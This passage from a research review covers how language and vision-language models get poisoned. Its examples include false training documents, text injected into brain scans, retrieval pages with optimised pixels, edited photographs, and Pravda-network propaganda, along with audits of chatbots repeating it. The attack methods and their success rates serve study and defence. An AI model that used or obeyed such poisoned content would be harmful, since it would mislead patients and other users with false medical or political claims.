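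General tests are at best a weak way to detect poisoning. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, some poisoned models in *ToxScreen* scored up to 10 points differently from matching clean models. But the study assumes that a defender has no clean model for comparison and so wouldn't know what score to expect.

Tian and Rizoiu illustrate the problem with a medical example, in which they taught Qwen3.5-9B that the spleen is on the right side of the body, when it is normally on the left. The model gave the false answer to all 12 of their targeted questions. They then tested it on MMLU, a standard set of 14,042 questions on many subjects. Only six of these mention the spleen. Two of the six ask where it is, and the model answered both correctly.

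Its overall score fell by 8.0 points, while a model trained on accurate documents about the spleen lost 7.8 points. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the false content, so the drop is little evidence of poisoning.

### What a persistence test needs

A test of whether the celery-seed claim lasts should use two copies of the same model. One would train on documents containing the false claim, and the other on matching documents that say the tea does not replace the tablets. Both would then get the same later training. Without the second copy, researchers could mistake the ordinary effects of extra training for damage caused by the falsehood, as the spleen example shows.

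The researchers need to test both copies before and after the later training. Suppose the poisoned copy at first makes the claim in 60% of answers and the clean copy in 5%. If the figures after later training are 20% and 5%, the gap has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 15, so about 27% of it remains. The final 20% alone wouldn't show whether the claim had faded or had never been stronger. Tests at several points in between would help show whether the claim is still fading or has levelled off.

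The later training should be run in three separate versions. Training on unrelated text would test whether the claim fades by itself. Training on a developer's normal mix of conversations and safety examples would test whether the claim would reach users. Training on accurate statements about the tea would test whether a known error can be repaired. Two million tokens may be too few to represent the training that a commercial model receives.

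A single question such as "Can celery-seed tea replace blood-pressure tablets?" isn't enough to show that the claim has gone. Researchers should also ask for a general briefing on high blood pressure, as Tian and Rizoiu did with the fires, and give the model a patient's list of medicines to see whether it would advise stopping any. They should have the model write out its answers and then read them, because some models in the capitals experiments wrote the false capital even though they gave the true one a higher score when offered both. Slocum and colleagues, who implanted false claims by fine-tuning, also tested whether those claims survived a challenge, which a patient or doctor might well make.

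The researchers should score each part of the claim separately. Otherwise, a model that forgets "after ten days" could pass while still saying that the tea replaces the tablets. They should also show the model the notice or a similar picture, because the portrait experiments in the previous section showed that typed corrections can leave a falsehood in place for questions that include an image.

Finally, researchers need to repeat the whole process with several training runs and several claims. Asking the same model hundreds of questions measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show whether another run would turn out differently. The three models trained on the misleading bushfire posts made the arrest claim in 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers, so a researcher who had trained only the first would have found little sign of a problem.

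## False text read at answer time: brain scans and document search

Other experiments leave the model's weights alone and measure how far it relies on false text that it reads while answering.

### A false report on a brain scan

In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models whether scans from 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. Some scans were unaltered, and others carried an injected radiology report in text that was either visible or invisible to people. The researchers analysed 27,000 answers. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis.

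Sensitivity is the share of scans with a tumour in which the model reports one. Specificity is the share of tumour-free scans in which the model reports no tumour. The false-positive rate is the share of tumour-free scans in which the model reports a tumour, or 1 minus the specificity.

The models were mediocre on unaltered scans, with a median sensitivity of 0.79 and a median specificity of 0.59, so a typical model reported a tumour in about 41 of every 100 tumour-free scans. With the visible report, specificity fell to 0.00 in all ten models. This means every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan, so the report evidently described one.

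Most written reports are right, so it is reasonable for a model to give them weight. But a useful second opinion would sometimes disagree with a report that the scan contradicts, and these models never did so on the tumour-free scans.

The hidden text, which a radiologist looking at the same image would not have noticed, had a weaker effect but still lowered median accuracy from 0.69 to 0.43. The median false-positive rate was 0.84.

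The researchers then added defensive prompts, called "immune prompting". When scans contained hidden text, these prompts lowered the median false-positive rate from 0.84 to 0.67 and raised accuracy to 0.56. Judging by the medians, they restored half of the lost accuracy and removed about 40% of the extra false positives. Three models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan.

Akbasli and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model, including software that checks images for text, records of each image's origin, and mandatory human review. Software could also mask any text it finds before the model receives the scan. But this would also remove genuine labels, such as the one marking the patient's left side, and the software would have to read hidden text at least as well as the model does.

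*AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports that a single false word cut the accuracy of three leading models on a skin cancer test from about 60% to nearly zero. The researchers always supplied the opposite of the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied the word would score zero however well it could interpret the picture. They call the result an upper bound on the vulnerability, not an estimate of how often such errors happen in practice.

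### Why words can outweigh the picture

Typed text has a similar effect. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays, adding either misleading text or misleading images. When misleading text changed a model's answer, the new answer matched the false label 74.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for misleading images. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), contradictory text cut accuracy to between 0.17 and 0.34, while replacing the image and keeping the original text made little difference for most models.

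One reason may be that some models hardly use the scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Four others did use the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same after the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite finding. If a model gets little from the scan, a line of text can easily decide its answer. The weak baseline in the brain-scan experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

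A model also has to read the text in an image to be misled by it. *MediConfusion* (2024) includes one medical image with the correct answer written on it. The commercial models and two open ones consistently got that question right, while none of the specialised medical models did. The researchers suggest that the medical models couldn't read the words. This is only one image, but it illustrates the trade-off that a model that can't read labels avoids being misled by them but also misses correct information.

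*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) examines how two generations of the Qwen vision-language models read text in images. Attention heads are small components that move information from one part of the input to another. The heads that matter for transcribing images overlap with those that find and copy information in general, so the model seems to process words in a picture with some of the same heads it uses for typed words. Switching those heads off to block false text would probably also stop the model from reading anything else.

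### When the input contradicts stored knowledge

The false text on the brain scans conflicted with the rest of the image. The fake clinic notice about celery-seed tea would instead conflict with what a model has learned about blood-pressure tablets. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied a conflict of this second kind in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*.

In one example, the model receives the typed statement "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo". It then has to say where the tower is, given either its name or a photograph of it. This tests whether a model resists a falsehood more when it has to recognise the subject by sight. It doesn't test false words in a picture, because the false statement is typed in both cases.

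The researchers built about 38,000 such conflicts about celebrities, buildings and artworks, and tested seven open models. They kept only the cases where a model could identify the subject and state the true fact. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Question | True answer when the subject is named | True answer when the subject is pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
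| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Country of a building | 35.2% | 55.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Artist of a work | 13.1% | 6.7% |

Most models still gave the true fact more often when given a picture, sometimes by a very large margin. Gemma-3-27B was the exception, with small differences that were mostly in the opposite direction. The effect also depended on the type of question, and for birth years the picture made little difference in any model.

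The explanation is timing. A model processes its input in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the input, and a block called an MLP adds information stored in the weights. When the prompt names the Eiffel Tower, attention in the early layers connects the name to the false statement, and the MLPs then add less of the true fact. If the prompt shows a picture of the tower instead, the model needs more layers to identify it, so the connection to the false statement comes too late and the MLPs add the true fact as usual.

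Paraselli and colleagues tested this account in the smaller model of each family. They measured the model's preference as

M = log P(stored answer) − log P(answer in the prompt),

which is positive when the model favours what it learned in training. Switching off a run of five MLPs at the picture's position lowered M, while doing the same at the position of a name had much less effect. Blocking attention from the name to the false statement raised M sharply. Most of that rise disappeared when the researchers put the MLPs' original outputs back, which suggests that the false statement works mainly by weakening the MLPs.

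In a third experiment, the researchers copied the model's late-stage representation of the picture into its first layer. This helped the model recognise the subject earlier, and its use of stored facts fell to nearly the level for named subjects. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help reliably, and gaps of 16 to 31 percentage points remained.

A patient who asks whether celery-seed tea can replace the tablets names the tea in words, and these models usually followed the prompt in that condition. But the claim about the tea would be in the pixels of the notice. If a model needs extra layers to read it, the claim might weaken stored knowledge less than the same sentence typed out. Researchers could test this by giving models each false sentence both as an image and as typed text.

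### How a search system fetches a page

In the examples so far, a person gave the model the image, but in document search, software chooses it. Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer questions from its thousand leaflets. The clinic could transcribe every page first, which might introduce errors, or it could store the pages as images.

To search the pictures, the software uses an embedding model to turn each page and each question into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then fetches the *k* pages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, where *k* is often between one and five, and a vision-language model reads them.

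Some systems compare one vector per page, using the cosine similarity described earlier for CLIP. ColPali, a widely used embedding model for documents, keeps many vectors per page, one for each small region. Its score is

S(question, page) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j),

where q_i is the vector for one token of the question and p_j the vector for one region of the page. Each token finds the region that suits it best, and the software adds up these best matches. The word "tea" might match a drawing of a cup or the printed word.

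To cause harm, the clinic notice has to get through both stages:

P(false answer) = P(fetched) × P(adopted, if fetched).

In a hypothetical case where the search fetched the notice for 80% of questions about blood pressure and the model repeated its claim in 70% of those cases, 56% of the answers would be false. A study needs to measure both stages to determine the risk to a user.

### Pages with optimised pixels

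Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested both stages by adding a single malicious page to a store. They used two document collections, one with 1,000 page images and 100 questions and the other with 1,538 page images and 52 questions. They tried three embedding models (CLIP, ColPali and GME) and three small vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

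In the main attack, a program with full access to the search model and the answering model made faint changes to a page's pixels until the search favoured the page and the answering model gave a planted answer. The page didn't need to contain a readable false sentence. In other versions, the attacker had no access to the target system, so the researchers either optimised the page against different models or asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a suitable one.

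These are the results for one question in the first collection, with five starting images for each attack:

| How the page was made | Runs in which the search ranked it first | Similarity of the model's answer to the planted one |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised with full access, CLIP search | 5 of 5 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Optimised with full access, ColPali search | 2–3 of 5 | 0.55–0.80 |
| Optimised with full access, GME search | 3–4 of 5 | 0.97–1.00 |
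| Optimised against other models | 0 | 0.46 |
| Drawn by Gemini | 3–5 of 5 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Drawn by GPT-5 | 1–2 of 5 | About 0.6–0.9 |

The last column shows similarity scores, not success rates, from a separate test in which the model received only the malicious page. Even the attack that failed completely scored 0.46, presumably because a right and a wrong answer to the same question share many words. Gemini's pages scored 0.40 to 0.55, so they seem to have had little effect on the model's answers even though they reached the model. GPT-5's pages were more persuasive, but the search ranked them first less often.

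Optimised pixels didn't work against models the attacker hadn't prepared for. The drawn pages did better, and Shereen and colleagues attribute their partial success to the words in them, which both the search and the answering model could read. Of the attacks in the study, these pages are the closest to the clinic notice. Shereen and colleagues claim in their list of contributions that several attacks succeeded without access to the models, but in their results section they call such attacks "not effective". The results for pages with readable text seem to fall between these two descriptions.

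The researchers also tried to make one page disrupt the answer to every question. When they had full access, CLIP ranked this page first for at least 90% of test questions. ColPali and GME never ranked it first, although it sometimes appeared among their top five. When the researchers had no access, the attack failed in almost every case.

In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) studied only the search stage, using about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They took pages unrelated to the questions and used the embedding model's weights to change the pixels so that the pages ranked higher. A single altered screenshot reached the top ten for 41.9% of questions with an embedding model called DSE and for 26.4% with ColPali. The attacker hadn't seen these questions, only others like them. For small groups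 of known questions, some attacks succeeded every time.

The 26.4% for ColPali is much higher than the result from Shereen and colleagues, whose disruptive page reached ColPali's top five for only about 5% of questions. Part of the gap is because the 26.4% counts places in the top ten, which are easier to get. Zhuang and colleagues also allowed much more visible changes, such as blurring or a patterned border, and their page didn't also have to control an answer. Their study doesn't show whether a model would have repeated anything from these pages.

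### False captions and edited photographs

Someone can also plant false evidence that makes sense to a human reader. In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) added pictures with false captions to two stores of captioned images. For a question about the colour of the Eiffel Tower, for example, the planted picture showed a red tower and its caption mentioned "warm red tones". The model received the caption as typed text along with the picture, so the study can't separate their effects.

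When the researchers had no access to any part of the system, these pairs produced the planted answer for 22% to 46% of questions from the MultimodalQA test and 15% to 20% from a second test, WebQA, depending on the models and search settings. When the researchers used the search model's weights to improve the pictures, the rates rose to 38% to 57% on MultimodalQA and 19% to 23% on WebQA.

In one WebQA setting, the search fetched the planted pair for 99.8% of questions, but the model gave the planted answer to only 23%. The model received two items per question on WebQA and one on MultimodalQA, and Ha and colleagues suggest that the second item often supplied the correct answer. The stores were small, with 229 and 2,115 entries, so the search had few other entries to choose over a planted pair.

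Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, dropped the false caption and put the falsehood in the picture alone. They edited photographs so that one visible detail, such as the colour of a bird or the thickness of its beak, supported a wrong answer. The edits added no new captions or floating text, but they could change lettering already in the scene, such as a road sign. The method is therefore not entirely free of text, although the paper describes the attack as purely visual.

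The researchers put each of 1,260 edited pictures into stores of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs. Some systems searched automatic captions, and others compared the question with the pictures directly. Six large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered from the top-ranked picture. In the largest stores, the whole attack succeeded for 40% to 65% of questions, although the attacker had no access to the system.

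Two features of the design probably make these rates higher than they would be in a real library. The stores held everyday photographs from public datasets, so they had few genuine pictures of a rare bird that could be retrieved instead of an edited one. The researchers also counted only pictures that passed a check for supporting the wrong answer, which excluded about 27% of their attempts.

Liang and colleagues also asked each question without a picture, to find out what the models already knew. When a model had answered correctly without one, the edited picture switched it to the planted answer 62.4% of the time on average. Paraselli and colleagues found that pictures help a model hold on to stored facts, but in their experiment the picture only identified the subject, and the falsehood was typed. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the picture was the false evidence, and many of the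 questions were about appearance, where it is reasonable to trust a photograph over memory.

A system that ignored its pictures would avoid the attack but answer less accurately. The models' average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 83.6% with the genuine photographs.

Colour changes were the most effective, producing the planted answer 86.9% of the time once the model had the picture. Edited signs produced it 78.6% of the time, and changes to a scene's layout 53.9%. Models may be less influenced by details they have trouble recognising, such as the number or arrangement of objects.

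### Which defences suit which images

The planted items in these studies differ in what a human reviewer could notice and in what the attacker needs.

| What is false or altered | Tested by | What a reviewer could see | Access to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable words on a page | Shereen and colleagues (drawn pages) | A false statement | Not needed |
| A caption and a matching picture | Ha and colleagues | A false statement | Not needed, but it helps |
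| A visible detail in a photograph | Liang and colleagues | A plausible photograph with a wrong detail | Not needed |
| Optimised pixels | Shereen and colleagues; Zhuang and colleagues | Anything from faint noise to a patterned border | Needed |

The clinic notice belongs in the first row. Software can transcribe its claim and check it, which is a weakness for a hoaxer. Liang and colleagues ran a jailbreak detector and a web-based fact-checker on the text that different attacks exposed. These checks frequently blocked attacks that used false text, and they blocked every example of one method that used hidden commands. They blocked only 22.8% of the edited photographs, because an automatic caption for a picture of a rooster is unlikely to mention how many toes it has. A program that looks for signs of image editing caught 3.9% of the edited photographs.

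Fetching more pages can weaken the effect of a false one. When Shereen and colleagues fetched five pages instead of one, an attack that had worked perfectly with CLIP stopped working. An attack designed for five pages regained part of the effect with CLIP, but not with ColPali or GME. For the edited photographs, fetching three pictures instead of one reduced the rate of planted answers only from 70.6% to 63.1%. Extra pages help if they contradict the false one, but the clinic's other leaflets may never mention celery-seed tea.

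Some systems have a second model check whether each item is relevant before the first one reads it. A false item written to match the question is very relevant to it, so it can pass this check. In experiments by Ha and colleagues, the check made the attack without access more successful. Adding a checker that could see the captions raised the rate of planted answers on MultimodalQA from 22.4% to 40.0% with one pair of models and from 26.4% to 46.4% with another.

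Shereen and colleagues also used a model as a judge to score whether the final answer was relevant and faithful to the page. Attacked answers scored close to zero with two of the three judges they tested. When the researchers optimised the page against a particular judge, the answers passed that judge but still failed the others. They conclude that judging doesn't make the system more robust, which is too pessimistic if the attacker doesn't know which judge is in use. A judge of this kind would be little help with the clinic notice, though, because "Yes, after ten days" is relevant to the patient's question and faithful to the leaflet.

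### How long the effect lasts

These studies did not measure answers after the planted item was removed from the store. But the falsehood is in the store, not in the model's weights, so it affects answers only while the search keeps fetching it. If the clinic's chatbot gets 20 questions a day about blood pressure and answers 56% of them falsely, as in the example above, it will give about 1,000 false answers in 90 days. It will give no new ones after an administrator deletes the leaflet.

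The administrator has to delete every copy the system can still read. A store of page images may also hold vectors, automatic captions and duplicates of the same leaflet. If the software collects pages from a website, the next update could bring the notice back.

The effect can also weaken without anyone deleting the false content. As Liang and colleagues enlarged one of their stores from 1,000 to 30,000 photographs, the share of questions for which the search fetched the edited picture fell from 92.8% to 79.8% with the best captioning model, and from 81.1% to 57.2% with the worst. A clinic that adds accurate leaflets about blood pressure might likewise push the notice down the ranking, perhaps faster, since the new leaflets would match the same questions.

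Replacing the embedding model would probably stop the search from retrieving a page with optimised pixels. In tests by Shereen and colleagues, such pages never reached the top five results of a search model they weren't made for. Replacing the model wouldn't protect against a notice in plain words, because the new search model would also match those words to the patient's question. Upgrading the answering model could even make things worse if the new one reads small print better.

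Deleting the picture doesn't remove its false claim from answers the chatbot has already given. A nurse may have pasted one into a patient's record, a patient may have posted one online, or the chatbot may save old conversations and use them later. The claim can then return as typed text, which a search for the original picture won't find.

An administrator can check whether a deletion worked by asking the same questions before and after it, in new conversations, and logging every item the software fetches. If the false answer persists and the log contains another copy or a saved reply, the administrator needs to delete that item too. If the answer persists when the software fetches nothing, the model is either guessing or relying on what it learned in training, and deleting more items from the store won't fix it.

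## Influence campaigns and the supply of misleading images

In most experiments so far, researchers made the false content themselves. Outside the laboratory, people already make many false pictures, though mostly to fool other people rather than AI models.

### How often false claims come as pictures

For *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks, articles in which organisations such as Snopes assess a claim. In recent years, about 80% of the false claims depended on a picture, video or recording. Text-recognition software found words in about 80% of the pictures, and in most of those the words helped to make the claim. The two percentages can't be multiplied to get the share of false claims that rely on text in a picture, because many claims relied on video instead.

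The pictures included screenshots of social media posts, mock news articles and fake official documents. The clinic notice about celery-seed tea would be one of the fake documents, which made up less than 10% of the pictures but seemed to be getting more common. Many other pictures paired a photograph, often a genuine one, with a false account of what it showed. Most of these had the false account on the picture itself, so people could share the claim without typing it. If they did, a text extractor would miss the claim.

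The survey is a limited measure of supply because it ended in November 2023, covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, and counts claims rather than copies. The raters examined about 46,600 pairings of a claim with a picture, so perhaps 37,000 of the pictures contained text. The LAION-2B dataset described earlier has more than a billion pictures with text. If each of the 37,000 appeared there once, they would make up about one in 30,000 of its pictures with text. The true share of false pictures is probably much higher, because fact-checkers never examine most false pictures and popular ones circulate in many copies.

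People also publish typed corrections to popular false pictures. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers have found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. A text corpus might therefore contain the correction to a viral screenshot but not the screenshot.

### What the Pravda network publishes

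The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is the campaign most often accused of targeting AI models, and it works mainly through ordinary web text. Its websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own stories. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the number of sites at about 150, citing NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network relies heavily on machine translation and targets more than 80 countries and regions.

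The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* gives about six million articles on 370 sites for 2025. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis of the German edition by a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR. That edition had published over 800,000 articles in three years, an average of about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day this June. Telegram channels made up 80% of its sources, and some of the articles included faked photographs.

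Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them, which is partly why researchers suspect the sites are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named the tactic "LLM grooming". Its account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, mentions only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots, while DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the intent almost certain.

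DFRLab also found the network's content in Common Crawl, along with what it calls further signs that models had ingested it. This makes it more plausible that models were trained on Pravda articles, but developers discard much of Common Crawl before training. Volný's article adds that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. This misreads the experiment by Souly and colleagues, which trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger rather than teaching them a fact.

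### A third of answers, or one in twenty

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard tested them on 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure from tests in April 2025. They ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini.

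The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules. They also objected that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and counted some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. But the prompts can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' failure rates. Five of the researchers' 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 failures had been among those answers, their failure rate would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of chatbots and stories, the scoring, or changes to the chatbots between the tests.

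Only 34 of the 416 answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. Four used the site to support a false claim. Of the other 30, one called the site a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts.

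This argument sets up a false choice. A network that publishes millions of articles will have some on subjects nobody else covers, and those are the ones a search will find most easily. A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event, and the researchers partly concede this when they note that voids may be created artificially. Their results are good evidence that the network had little influence on well-covered topics, but not that nobody was trying to exploit the gaps.

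### Audits in 2026

Later audits have found different rates. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested chatbots on five false Pravda stories, and the chatbots repeated them as true in half of cases, according to Pplware. The rise from 33% could easily reflect which stories NewsGuard picked, since it used only five.

The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian outlet, the EU-sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which relays a report in The Observer.

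In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse.

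The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions chosen because they were expected to cause problems. The questions covered claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of 128 answers. However, Claude presented them as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%, or 20% and 34% of all answers.

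| Audit | Date | False claims tested | What counts in the rate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published March 2025 | 15 Pravda stories | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | Claims in 13 prompts, mostly narrow | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, reported by Pplware | January 2026 | 5 Pravda stories | Repeating the claim as true | 50% |
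| Demos, reported by InternetUA | July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| NPR | July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| GDI | Published October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Presenting the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the audits used different claims, chatbots and scoring rules. Google also objected that NPR's questions were rare and did not represent normal use. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

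Chatbots' answers can also vary by chance and by language. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as fact. France 24 reporters asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. According to Pplware, Copilot correctly rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene.

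### Why audits rarely separate training from search

All six chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, so their false answers may not have come from stored knowledge. Web access also complicates comparisons over time. NewsGuard's audit of false news claims, which isn't limited to Pravda, found that the failure rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that, between those dates, developers gave the chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions. Either change could raise the rate without any new falsehood in a model's training data.

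Checking the citations doesn't solve the problem. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without links may still have come from a search.

The date of a claim is a better clue to whether a chatbot learned it in training or found it by searching. The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026, and Claude's answer quoted a Russian report from 19 July. A model whose training ended before then could only have found that report by searching. The stories NPR tested first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so its test probably measured search more than stored knowledge. The stories in the March 2025 audit went back to 2022 and could have reached the chatbots through training or search.

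GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the block and for one afterwards. Without the block, 13 of the 34 answers agreed with the false claim, compared with 10 of 34 with it. The sample is too small to tell whether the block had any effect on agreement. Some answers may still have agreed because other websites carried the same claims, or because the model accepted the premise of the question.

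Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open models, which they can run without a search tool. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open-weight models fine-tuned from the same base for different languages. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly, so a model's intended audience evidently doesn't reliably predict what it has learned.

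The strongest evidence that models learn propaganda from their training data comes from ordinary state media articles, not images. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched open training corpora for state-coordinated text, ran pretraining experiments and audited commercial models. They conclude that government control of the media already influences what models say through their training data. State media can make up a large share of the web text in languages that have little other text online. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media articles accounted for up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

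### Cases carried by pictures or PDFs

Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media promoted a fake video in the style of the French magazine *Le Point* that claimed thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. In one failure in NPR's test, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by *Le Point*, which had never published one. It added, in the sixth paragraph of its answer, that it couldn't find official confirmation.

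The false branding evidently made it into the answer, but NPR doesn't trace how. Meta AI could have found a typed article about the video without ever processing the video itself. A fake newspaper screenshot could mislead a chatbot in the same way once other people had written about it.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes another case, in which Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review) about it. At least one preprint stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

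By April 2024, Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini gave blue light as the cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that described the symptoms without naming the disease. Other scientists cited the preprints, apparently without reading them.

The invented name shows where the falsehood started, but not how it reached each chatbot. The gap was a few months at most, which is short for a new training run, so live search is the more likely explanation, at least for Copilot, which was part of the Bing search engine. The case shows that chatbots will repeat a planted medical falsehood. But it gives no evidence about words stored only as pixels, because the blog posts were ordinary web text and preprints normally contain text that software can copy without OCR.

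The test is also hard to repeat, because bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page and a newer model may have learned from news coverage that the disease is fake.

### What developers have said about filtering

A Meta spokesperson told NPR that the company's protections begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". In response to the Demos report, OpenAI said it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns. In these statements, neither company said whether its filters read words in pictures.

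The developers of TildeOpen removed websites under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from their training data, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They believe nobody had described such filtering for a language model before. Blocking a website removes its articles, but not screenshots of them posted on sites that aren't blocked.

Claims from blocked sites can also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found Wikipedia articles that linked to Pravda pages. If an editor repeats a claim from one of those pages in an article, a developer who blocks the Pravda sites but trains on Wikipedia will still collect it.

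### How visible a change would be

None of these audits or cases documents a campaign that changed a model's stored knowledge through text in images, but they weren't designed to detect one, so they can't rule one out.

A small change in medical advice would be harder to notice than a large change involving a strange word such as "bixonimania". Suppose false notices about celery-seed tea raised the share of a model's answers endorsing the claim from 5% to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 430 answers from that model, and as many from a clean copy, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, NPR asked each chatbot 30 questions, two on each story.

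Outsiders can't make that clean copy of a commercial model. They could use an older version instead, but it would differ in many other ways. The developer is better placed because it can search its own transcriptions and captions for the claim.
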